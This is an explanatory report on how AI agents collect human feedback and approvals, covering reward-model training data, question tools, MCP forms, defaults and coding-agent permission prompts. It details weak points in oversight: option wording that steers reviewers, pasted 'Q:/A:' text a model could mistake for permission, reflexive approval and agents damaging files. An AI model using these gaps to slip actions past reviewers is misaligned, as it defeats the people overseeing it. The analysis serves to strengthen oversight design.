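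The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, then

P(reviewer prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose an agent has drafted two covering emails to the auditor, A and B, and the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a reviewer will prefer A 73% of the time. If the scores were equal, the figure would be 50%. If a third email, C, had a score of 0, the formula would predict that reviewers prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if nobody had compared those two.

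Training uses the same formula to fit the scores to reviewers' choices. For each comparison, the reward model incurs a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the reviewer's choice. If it gave A a probability of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 when the reviewer picks A and 1.31 when the reviewer picks B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty, so a choice changes them more when the model gave it a low probability.

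The prediction depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as −30 and −31, so a score on its own doesn't show whether a response is good. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that its best reward model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard benchmark, and that a score can only be interpreted by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. If both emails attach the payroll sheet, a reviewer can still say that A is more polite, and the reward model will learn to favour polite emails that leak bank details.

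### What ratings and attribute scores add

A rating gives each response a number on a fixed scale. Developers can train a reward model to predict that number directly by minimising squared error. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means "perfectly helpful", both emails to the auditor could get a 0, which a comparison cannot record.

Attribute scores divide the rating into several parts, which makes the task a multi-field request. *HelpSteer* (2023) contains 37,120 responses, which about 200 reviewers in the United States scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer can see from these scores, for example, that a response is accurate but too long. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), has 21,362 responses scored by about 1,000 reviewers. Each reviewer rated two responses to the same prompt one after the other, so the ratings already involved some comparison.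 The developers chose this method because their early analysis suggested that it gave better calibrated scores.

Wang and colleagues tested ratings against comparisons on the same prompts and responses. After rating both responses, the reviewers said which was "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and wrote a short reason. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could say neither response was valid.

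The comparisons and ratings mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. When the ratings were tied, reviewers still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons picked up differences that a five-point scale missed.

Reviewers agreed only moderately about these preferences. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept the three most similar answers for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those answers were far apart, and dropped another 22% where the average preference was close to zero. The increase came from removing disagreements rather than from more careful judging, though the remaining data may well be better for training.

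The researchers then trained separate reward models on each type of answer, all from the same starting model. They tested these reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model has to pick the better of two responses.

| What the reward model learned from | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
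| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the Bradley-Terry penalty by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" counts three times as much as a "slightly better". With that change, comparisons did about as well as ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data doesn't matter too much as long as training uses all the information in the answer. The gaps are small and come from one benchmark, so they are better evidence that the formats perform similarly than that any of them is best.

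The attribute scores didn't improve the overall result here, but they can still help a developer understand why a response did badly. They could matter more to an agent waiting for permission, which can learn much more about what to fix from "Accurate: yes; suitable for the auditor: no" than from a 2 out of 4.

### How often ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found much less agreement between ratings and comparisons. They used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated single responses from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the two responses in each pair, with the option to call them equal. The researchers combined three workers' answers for each item and converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which response in each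 pair scored higher.

| | Compared as equal | First preferred | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats produced the same verdict on 40.6% of the pairs. Chance would produce about 33% agreement with these totals, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.11. However, the formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of cases. In the other disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner.

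Different people did the rating and the comparing, so the 59.4% doesn't show that individuals contradicted themselves. Some of the disagreement must come from ordinary differences of opinion. The paper also measures agreement among workers who all used comparisons, which helps estimate how much. This measure gives half a point when only one side says "equal". By that measure, a fourth worker agreed with the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time. Scoring the table the same way gives about 63%.

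Changing the format may therefore have added little to the disagreement that different people produce anyway. This is only a rough check. Combining three answers on each side should remove some of the noise, so format may still have a real effect. Wang and colleagues' reviewers compared the responses just after rating them and may have wanted to be consistent, which could have hidden an effect of format. A cleaner experiment would have the same people rate and compare the same responses on separate occasions.

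The workers' explanations suggest that the format can change what people pay attention to. In one example, the workers who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Those who rated the responses separately marked the denser response down for its density and for not following the instructions.

Bansal and colleagues also tested how the feedback format affects model evaluation. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo to produce both kinds of feedback because they had too few human answers. Alpaca-7B then generated 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. People judged the selected responses against those from an older OpenAI model, either by comparing the two directly or by rating each one separately.

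When people compared the responses, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with a reward model trained on ratings and 45.1% with one trained on comparisons. Training on comparisons thus appeared to raise the win rate about twice as much as training on ratings, by 11.2 percentage points against 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 4.3 points and training on ratings raised it by 5.

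According to the paper, each evaluation format favours the model trained on that format. The 0.7-point difference under ratings is too small to support this for ratings, but the comparison-trained model's clear lead did disappear when the evaluation switched from comparisons to ratings. A company that both trains and tests with comparisons could overestimate how much its model has improved. The same concern applies to Handa and colleagues, who used pairwise choices to test a predictor built for pairwise choices.

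### Written criticism and edits

A written criticism such as "The payroll sheet shouldn't be in here" can identify the problem an agent needs to fix, unlike a comparison or a rating. But training a reward model on written reasons doesn't necessarily improve it. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write out the reviewer's reason and then state which response was better. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for the same kind of model trained to give only the choice. They suspect that the model could work out for itself why one response was better, and that this was more effective than imitating human explanations. They also warn that they had only about 6,600 tasks and gave reviewers little guidance on what to write, so more structured reasons might have worked better.

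Later work has used written criticism to revise responses as well as to score them. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides free-text feedback on 81,642 responses and human edits of 14,461. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries took part. Each piece of feedback had to begin with "The response is … helpful", filling the blank with one of five words from "not" to "perfectly", and then explain why in two to ten sentences. Software can therefore extract the rating from the first sentence without interpreting the free text that follows.

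A separate group of people edited the responses based on this feedback. Early on, they often ignored it and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Edits that ignored the feedback shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed it lengthened them by 33. The researchers suggest that editors found it easier to delete text than to write more. They had some of the work redone and asked every editor to summarize their changes. A language model then checked each summary against the feedback, and the researchers excluded any feedback that the summary didn't address.

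The team also discarded feedback from reviewers who disagreed with the majority about a response's helpfulness, because an early inspection suggested that they tended to be mistaken. This is a reasonable way to clean training data, but it would be dangerous in oversight. If four reviewers find the expenses report good and a fifth objects to the payroll sheet, the fifth reviewer's feedback matters most.

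The researchers used the data to train one model to criticise a draft and another to edit it. With these two models added, an existing 70-billion-parameter model scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark on which another language model judges the answers, compared with 90.4 for OpenAI's o1-preview. These results date from March 2025, and newer models have since replaced both systems. The scores show that written feedback can be useful for training, but not that it is more useful than ratings from the same reviewers.

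People's opinions of a criticism are also an imperfect guide to its value. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) had people judge criticisms written by several language models and the revisions that resulted. They preferred one baseline's criticisms to those of the other two, but all three led to revisions of about the same quality. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) includes a stricter test of what a criticism contributes. It instructs a language model to revise a response by making only the changes that the criticism calls for and leaving any other errors alone. This keeps the model from making improvements of its own, which was the problem with *HelpSteer3*'s editors.

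### Marking the passages to change

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent comparison of feedback types. Reviewers chose between two long responses, as usual, but also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each. Some evaluations of translation quality mark errors in a similar way.

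The researchers built the list of reasons from open answers, as survey designers recommend. In a pilot study, three reviewers marked up 100 responses and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers grouped these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Four new reviewers then ticked reasons from this list and could add free text. Across 277 responses, they marked 1,303 passages they disliked and 145 they liked.

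A language model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each version became a training example meant to be better than the one before. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on either these rewrites or the plain choices between two responses. Four people then judged the trained models in 263 comparisons on 40 new prompts.

The model trained on plain choices got an Elo score of 1465, and the one trained on step-by-step rewrites got 1634. Elo scores use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, so a gap of 169 points means that people should prefer the second model about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, or from just over 50% to about 81%, so the advantage could be very small. A model trained only on the original response and the final rewrite scored 1612, which wasn't significantly different from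 the step-by-step model's score.

The experiment tested the whole process, not just the form of the feedback. Choosing between two responses can only reward text the model has already written, while the marked passages led to new text that might be better than either response. CH-Wang and colleagues also say they don't know whether the method would help larger models.

Reviewers agreed moderately on which response was better (kappa 0.47), but hardly ever marked exactly the same passages for the same reasons. The researchers don't regard this as active disagreement, because nobody had asked the reviewers to find every fault, and one reviewer might well have endorsed another's marks. An unmarked passage, like an unticked box in a survey, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer saw nothing to mark.

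The extra detail added little time. Reviewers spent an average of 455 seconds on a pair of responses with the full procedure and 419 seconds when they only had to choose, a difference of 9%. The researchers think the difference was small because most of the work was reading two long responses to a deliberately difficult question. This may not be true of approval requests. If a request takes 30 seconds to review, an extra 36 seconds would more than double the time.

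## Multiple-choice questions and forms in AI agents

An agent may stop partway through a task because it needs an answer to a question that nobody wrote in advance. Several developers therefore let the language model write the question, usually with a list of possible answers, and send it to the user.

### A question in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude language models, and its tool for asking questions is AskUserQuestion. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build their own applications on the same software, describes how a question travels:

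1. Claude calls the tool with one to four questions. Each question has its full text, a header of up to 12 characters, two to four options, and a setting that allows either one selection or several. Each option has a label and a description.
2. The software pauses the agent.
3. The developer's application shows the questions, for example in a terminal or on a web page.
4. The application returns a record that pairs the text of each question with the label of the chosen option.
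5. Claude reads the record and carries on.

In the auditor example, the question might be "Which version should the auditor get?", with the header "Version" and the options "Full report" and "Summary only". If the reviewer picks the second option, Claude receives the question paired with "Summary only".

The descriptions can affect what a reviewer notices. "Full report: all nine sheets, including payroll" would alert a reviewer who hadn't opened the file, while "Full report: everything the auditor needs" would reassure them. The model writes the options and their descriptions, and the application's developer can't add their own questions to this exchange.

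According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code shows an "Other" row and a notes field, so reviewers can type an answer that isn't on the list. It passes typed answers to Claude in neutral wording so that Claude follows them, even if the reviewer asks it to wait or to explain first. Developers who build their own applications have to add the "Other" choice themselves, or reviewers can choose only from the listed options.

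In a more recent edition of Anthropic's guide, an application can also accept a general reply. The reviewer can dismiss the questions and write something else, such as "Why does the auditor need this at all?", and Claude receives that instead of the list of answers.

Small details in the code can determine whether a condition added to a selection is kept. The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's guide includes the same sample program in Python and TypeScript, and both versions let the reviewer enter an option's number or type a reply. Suppose the reviewer types "1, but take the payroll sheet out first". The Python version passes on the whole sentence because part of it isn't a number. The TypeScript version splits the reply at the comma, keeps the 1, discards the rest and returns "Full report". Both are teaching examples, not Claude Code's own code, but a developer who copied the TypeScript version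 would lose the reviewer's condition without any error message.

### Text questions and other variations

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, has a similar tool named ask_user. Its instructions let the language model ask for plain text, a choice of one option, or a choice of several. Both types of choice question always include "Other" as an option.

The text type is useful when the model would have to guess at the options. AskUserQuestion would need at least two options even for a question like "What should the covering email say about the late invoices?", and the reviewer might settle for one of them. With ask_user, the model can leave the answer entirely to the reviewer.

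Reviewers must answer LangChain's questions unless the model marks them as optional. If a reviewer leaves an optional question that allows several answers untouched, the model receives an empty list. For "Which sheets should I remove?", an empty list could mean that the reviewer wants to remove none or that they skipped the question, and a blank tick box in a survey is ambiguous in the same way.

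Part of a free-text answer can also be mistaken for a separate question and answer. LangChain's *ask user*, the documentation of the code behind the tool, explains that the software turns the questions and answers into a transcript, with "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer. The software doesn't check what the answers contain. If a reviewer pasted in an email containing "Q: May I include payroll? A: Yes", the model could take it for the reviewer's permission.

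Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, can ask users yes/no questions as well as questions answered from a list or in text. Its *Ask User Tool* gives the yes/no example "Do you want to deploy the application now?" By contrast, *ask user* from OpenClaw, an open-source agent, tells the model not to ask users whether it may proceed or to have them confirm its plan. LangChain likewise tells its model to skip simple yes/no confirmations and use its best judgment.

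| Tool | Types of question | Where free text goes | If the reviewer doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | One choice, several choices | "Other" row or notes field | The agent waits, unless the user has set a time limit |
| LangChain | Text, one choice, several choices | Text question or "Other" | If the reviewer cancels, the model gets "(cancelled)" for every question |
| Gemini CLI | One choice, several choices, text, yes/no | Text question | The agent waits for an answer or a dismissal |
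| OpenClaw | One choice, several choices | A text entry that the software adds | After a time limit, the agent continues on its best judgment |

Tools like these mainly collect requirements and preferences. A separate permission system usually determines which actions need approval, and the model can't skip those prompts by not asking. But the model chooses whether to use a question tool, so a reviewer may not hear about the payroll sheet if the model never identified it as a problem.

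### When the right option is missing

A model that overlooks the payroll sheet will probably also leave "Full report, no payroll" off its list of options. The reviewer can add that option under "Other" only if they already know about the payroll sheet and are willing to type. Most voters in Pew's survey whose answer wasn't listed seem to have chosen a listed one instead.

OpenClaw also influences the reviewer's choice by instructing the model to list its recommended option first and add "(Recommended)" to the label. Position alone usually has a small effect in surveys, but the endorsement could also produce automation bias. It saves the reviewer time when the model is right. To measure how much it misleads reviewers when the model is wrong, a developer could remove "(Recommended)" from a random half of the questions and compare the choices.

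Lists have a clear advantage when the alternative is to write out an exact answer. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) deals with software that writes a program from a user's examples. Several programs may fit the same examples, so the software has to ask the user which one they meant. An older method shows the user a new input and has them type the correct output. The paper replaces this with a multiple-choice question, which people in its user study answered 38% more accurately and slightly faster.

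In two tasks with images, people took slightly longer over the multiple-choice questions but were 52% and 60% more accurate, so the time saved doesn't explain the whole gain. The researchers suggest that the written descriptions and short lists reduced ambiguity. However, people who typed their answers in this study had to give exact outputs, in some cases whole tables. Typing an instruction such as "leave out the payroll" is much easier, so the study doesn't show that lists work better than letting reviewers answer in their own words.

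### What happens when nobody answers

In July 2026, Anthropic changed AskUserQuestion so that Claude no longer continues by default when a question goes unanswered. Users can still set a time limit of one, five or ten minutes. When the time runs out, Anthropic's software submits any options the user has already selected and notifies Claude that the user may be away. Claude then proceeds on its own judgment. A countdown appears for the last 20 seconds, and pressing any key restarts the timer.

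Submitting a partial selection can be worse than submitting nothing. Suppose Claude asks which sheets to remove from a report. The reviewer ticks "Travel", then opens the report in another window to check the payroll, and the timer runs out and submits the selection. Claude receives only "Travel", which looks like a decision to keep everything else. On some terminals, returning to the window also restarts the timer, but that doesn't help a reviewer who is still reading the report.

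OpenClaw allows a time limit of between 30 seconds and an hour on questions. If no answer arrives in that time, the model is notified and makes the decision itself. That is reasonable for a question about the layout of a report, but not for one about whether to send it. In Claude Code, the time limit never applies to permission prompts.

### Forms from outside tools

The Model Context Protocol is a standard that connects agents to outside tools, such as a calendar or a file-sharing service. The program that provides the tool is the server, and the application the agent runs in is the client. In the June 2025 version, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) introduced forms that servers can show to users. The server's developer would typically write the form in advance, whereas a model writes its multiple-choice questions on the spot.

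The July 2026 version changed how the form reaches the user by replacing server-initiated requests with "multi round-trip requests" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When the agent calls the file-sharing tool to send the report, the server replies that it needs more information and attaches a form. The client shows the form to the reviewer and repeats the call with the answers. The server doesn't have to keep anything in memory while it waits.

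Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation*, the current specification, allows these kinds of field:

- Text, with an optional minimum and maximum length, and an optional format such as an email address or a date.
- A number or whole number, with an optional minimum and maximum.
- Yes or no.
- One choice from a list.
- Several choices from a list, with an optional minimum and maximum number.

Any field can have a default value. Choice lists have no built-in "Other", so a developer who wants one has to add a text field. A field can't contain other fields, so a form can't, for example, collect a name and an email address for each of an unknown number of recipients.

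The multi-field request to the auditor's reviewer could look like this as a form:

```json
{
  "mode": "form",
  "message": "How should the expenses report go to the auditor?",
  "requestedSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "version": {
        "type": "string",
        "title": "Version",
        "oneOf": [
          { "const": "full", "title": "Full report" },
          { "const": "summary", "title": "Summary only" }
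        ]
      },
      "payroll": {
        "type": "boolean",
        "title": "Include the payroll sheet"
      },
      "expiry": {
        "type": "integer",
        "title": "Days until the link expires",
        "minimum": 1,
        "maximum": 30,
        "default": 14
      },
      "comment": {
        "type": "string",
        "title": "Comment",
        "maxLength": 500
      }
    },
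    "required": ["version", "payroll"]
  }
}
```

The part under "requestedSchema" is the schema, a description of the answer that the server will accept. The reviewer sees the titles, while the software receives the short values, such as "full". Suppose the reviewer picks "Full report", answers no to the payroll question, leaves the 14 alone and writes no comment. The client returns:

```json
{
  "action": "accept",
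  "content": {
    "version": "full",
    "payroll": false,
    "expiry": 14
  }
}
```

The server can now remove the payroll sheet and send the rest. Model Context Protocol's software kit checks submitted answers against the schema before passing them to the server's code. An expiry of 90 days or a missing answer about payroll would fail that check.

A valid answer can still be a bad one, since the form would have passed the same check if the reviewer had said yes to payroll. The permitted schemas also cannot make one field depend on another, so the server's own code has to catch contradictions between fields.

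Less obviously, a yes/no field can record an answer the reviewer never gave. The specification lets each client decide how to display the form, so one might show two buttons and another a tick box. If a client reports an empty tick box as "no", a reviewer can answer a required question without looking at it. In this form, that would keep the payroll sheet out of the email, but it would send the sheet if the field were titled "Remove the payroll sheet".

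### Accept, decline and cancel

The "action" in the reply has three possible values. "Accept" means the reviewer submitted the form, "decline" means they explicitly refused, and "cancel" means they dismissed it without choosing, for example by closing the window. The specification suggests that a server might respond to a decline by offering alternatives and to a cancellation by asking again later.

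These actions apply to the form, not the email. A reviewer who declines might object to sending the report, or might not want to answer the questions. The specification requires servers to handle both cases but leaves the details to the developer. For the auditor's report, the safe choice is to send nothing until someone accepts.

"Cancel" also covers technical failures, such as a browser that doesn't load, so a log of cancellations mixes reviewers who backed out with reviewers who never saw the question. The Agent Client Protocol, a related standard for connecting an agent to the program people use it through, separates some of these cases. Its forms are based on the July 2026 rules, but a client that can't display a form should report an error instead of a decline or a cancellation, since those responses indicate a choice by the user.

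It also leaves unanswered fields out of the reply and recommends that both sides check the answers. If one value is invalid, the receiver rejects only that value. A wrongly typed expiry then wouldn't erase the reviewer's answer about payroll, but the agent would still need to decide whether to go ahead without an expiry.

### No passwords in forms

The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from using a form to ask for passwords, payment credentials, access tokens or API keys, which are codes that let one program use another. Whatever someone types into a form passes through the client, which might store it in a log or show it to the language model. The server must instead send a link to a separate web page where the person can enter the secret. Forms can still ask for names and email addresses.

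The client has to show which site the link leads to and get the person's consent before opening it. Here "accept" means only that the person agreed to open the page. They may still close it without entering anything, so the server can't treat "accept" as proof of payment.

A malicious server could ignore the ban, so the specification requires clients to show clearly which server sent the request and to offer a way to decline it. The Agent Client Protocol also forbids agents from falling back on a form when the client can't open links.

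### Prefilled answers

Clients that support default values should fill them in before the reviewer sees the form. In the example above, the server receives an expiry of 14 whether the reviewer considered the number or never read the field.

The best evidence on prefilled numbers comes from opioid prescriptions. Many prescribing systems fill in a number of tablets, which the doctor can change. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* describes a randomised trial at 36 clinical sites, with 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients. In the trial, a default of 10 tablets modestly but significantly reduced the quantity that prescribers first ordered, without a significant increase in patients' use of health services. The total amount of opioids prescribed over the following 30 days didn't differ significantly, though the trial may have been too small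 to detect a difference.

Other studies mostly found similar effects. In the review *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids*, six of the eight articles on default quantities reported lower doses. This is more relevant to oversight than most survey evidence because prescribers are experts who regularly make these decisions and are accountable for them.

Removing a default can also change decisions. One emergency department's system filled in 20 tablets by default for a common opioid painkiller. After the hospital removed this default and required prescribers to enter a number themselves, they prescribed 15% fewer tablets per prescription, according to *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*. That came to about 3,200 fewer tablets in four months. There was no significant reduction among surgical residents or surgical prescribers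 who weren't doctors. These groups may have kept the habit of writing 20, or 20 may have suited their patients. The study compared prescriptions before and after the change, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the drop.

These studies show that defaults change decisions. None of them had a correct number of tablets to compare against, though, and a smaller prescription isn't always better.

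Researchers can measure this pull more precisely when people first give an answer of their own:

weight of advice = (final answer − own first answer) / (suggested answer − own first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the suggestion, and 1 means they adopted it completely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without a suggestion from an AI system. The average weight was 0.51, so on average they moved about halfway towards the suggestion. If the same weight applied to the auditor's link, a reviewer who would have chosen 4 days would choose about 9 after seeing a suggestion of 14.

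Moving halfway can be sensible if the adviser is about as accurate as the person. But the pathologists moved towards the suggestion whether it improved their estimate or made it worse, and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure. Their suggestion came from a system that had analysed the sample, while a developer may have typed the 14 into a form without much thought. Reviewers might give the number less weight if they knew that.

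Defaults can be useful when reviewers are inattentive. If the payroll field starts at "no", a reviewer who clicks straight through won't leak the bank details. The log will then contain a sensible answer but no evidence that anyone considered the question.

A required field with no default forces the reviewer to enter something, even a guess. For the payroll field, a required list of "Yes", "No" and "Not sure", with nothing preselected, would avoid both a default and a forced guess.

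Developers can test a form for this problem before they use it. In *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms* (2025), researchers logged people's keystrokes, clicks and final entries as they entered records into a form. Each set of records had 11 that fitted the form's fields and 15 designed not to. An agent's developer could similarly test a form with a few requests that don't fit its fields, such as sending two auditors different versions of a report, and see what people enter.

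### Questions before an answer, and checking afterwards

A good question can improve an agent's work and still make the reviewer less careful with the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this online with 180 people. Each person made three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip, with an AI assistant. Half got the assistant's recommendation directly. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options that described a benefit and a drawback.

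Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with an open preference. In one scenario, the participant needed a smart lock within a week but could install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts and never about the requirements.

The researchers had prepared the assistant's paragraphs in advance. Each participant saw one recommendation that met every requirement and two that each had one planted fault. A faulty paragraph might respect the participant's wish to install the lock themselves but recommend a lock that takes two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the fault by checking the recommendation against them. They could accept the recommendation unchanged or mark paragraphs for revision and write what they wanted.

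| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Average time deciding what to change | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

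All these differences were statistically significant. Participants who had answered questions also felt the assistant understood their requirements better, but they didn't report significantly more trust in it. A general measure of trust might therefore miss this change in behaviour.

Participants who were asked questions accepted more faulty recommendations, mostly when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about. They accepted those recommendations unchanged 60% of the time. When the fault was in the part the assistant hadn't asked about, the rate was 43%, close to the 39% among people who got no questions. Participants also named the fault in their written requests less often when it was in a part they had been asked about (23% against 37%).

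The questions raised the miss rate, the share of faulty recommendations that participants accepted, from 39% to 52%. They also lowered the share of correct recommendations that participants sent back from 39% to 24%. A rough calculation from these averages gives a d′ of about 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them. This suggests that participants who answered questions were about as good at telling correct recommendations from faulty ones, but more willing to accept either kind.

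But some of the extra acceptance was a real benefit of asking. Without questions, the assistant picked the preferences at random, so participants had good reason to ask for changes even when a recommendation was correct. When the assistant asked first, change requests based on personal preference fell from 19% of recommendations to 11%.

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations for the reduced checking. Participants may have felt a topic was settled once they had discussed it, or they may have looked less closely at a paragraph that matched their stated preference. They may also have read faster because the topics were already familiar. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

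It also had no group that answered in free text, so it can't separate the effect of choosing from a list from the effect of being asked and then getting a recommendation based on the answers. Participants who typed "I'd rather install it myself" might have become just as careless about the delivery date, or they might have thought about the requirement while typing.

Oversight of an agent differs from this experiment in other ways. The participants didn't have to live in the chosen apartment, and the recommendations were only about 200 words long. The planted faults were relatively easy to check. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error, so the main experiment left out factual errors.

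Many participants suspected a problem but didn't act on it. After the experiment, the researchers explained each fault and asked whether the participant had noticed it. Participants who said they had noticed the specific problem kept the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected a problem kept it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who said they had noticed nothing. Participants answered after learning about the fault, so some may have remembered suspicions they never had.

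The researchers suggest that an assistant could run extra checks on the parts of its work that use a person's answers, because people are less likely to catch mistakes there. They also suggest asking the person, after the recommendation, to compare it with their requirements. For the auditor's report, the agent might ask which version to send, prepare the email, and then show the list of attached sheets next to the auditor's original request.

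## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent edits files, starts programs and fetches things from the internet by running commands on a developer's computer. A permission prompt shows the developer such a command and asks for approval before it runs. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, it could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The company reasoned that most users were developers, who could judge a command by reading it.

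Developers can't always tell what a command will do by reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems that agents caused with people's files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, and some reports had both problems. Prompts usually show a command instead of its effect on the files, so a developer can approve a short, familiar command that starts a script they have never read.

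### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts behind either figure or explain why they differ. Users may have grown more careless, or Claude may have been asking about different things.

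Claude can also write out a plan before it starts work and ask the user to approve that. Users reject plans far more often:

| Request | Approved | Rejected | Most information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt, March 2026 | 93% | 7% | 0.37 bits |
| Permission prompt, August 2026 | 97% | 3% | 0.19 bits |
| Plan, August 2026 | 61% | 39% | 0.96 bits |

Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that users look harder at plans. That may well be true, but the two requests differ in much more than format. A plan comes up less often and gives the user more to disagree with. It also arrives before Claude has done any work, so rejecting it wastes little and may just be how the user asks for a small change. A permission prompt concerns one step in a job the user has already requested, and refusing it holds up the job. The people who ask for plans may also be fussier than those who don't.

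The length of plans alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps and rejects any plan that contains such a step. If the objections are independent, a plan with 16 steps has a 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61 chance of approval. The user would then reject 39% of plans, even if they examined each step no more closely than in a permission prompt.

A fair comparison would show the same actions, with planted faults, to half the reviewers as a plan and to the other half as separate prompts. In practice, an agent can combine the two requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) mentions Devin, a coding agent that asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished changes. Plan approval can't cover a dangerous command that the agent chooses only after it has started work.

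### Why an approval rate can't reveal the miss rate

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, and one who never reads them would approve 100%. An approval rate of 97% is lower than both, so it doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is careless.

At 97%, a reviewer refuses 30 commands in every 1,000, and at most one of those is dangerous. One reviewer might refuse the dangerous command and 29 safe ones. Another might refuse 30 safe ones and let the dangerous one through. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the first has a miss rate of 0% and the second a miss rate of 100%. If p is the share of commands that are dangerous, then

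approval rate = p × miss rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false refusal rate)

When p is 0.001, raising the miss rate from 0% to 100% changes the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The approval rate therefore depends almost entirely on how reviewers treat safe commands.

The amount of information in each answer also doesn't show whether users review prompts carefully. At 97% approval, an answer carries at most about 0.19 bits, but the perfect reviewer in this example would supply only about 0.011. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, but it acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so evidence of reflexive approval has to come from something other than the approval rate.

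### What developers say they do

Some support comes from developers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 107 others about permissions.

In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some said they look at only part of the request, such as the file it names (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these answers are self-reported, they probably overstate how careful people are.

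Of the respondents, 76.6% said they check more carefully when the agent requests permission to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible if it works, but it depends on the prompt looking risky, and a prompt to run a harmful script with an innocuous name doesn't look risky.

One interviewee complained that approving something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic describes many of these rules as nearly equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

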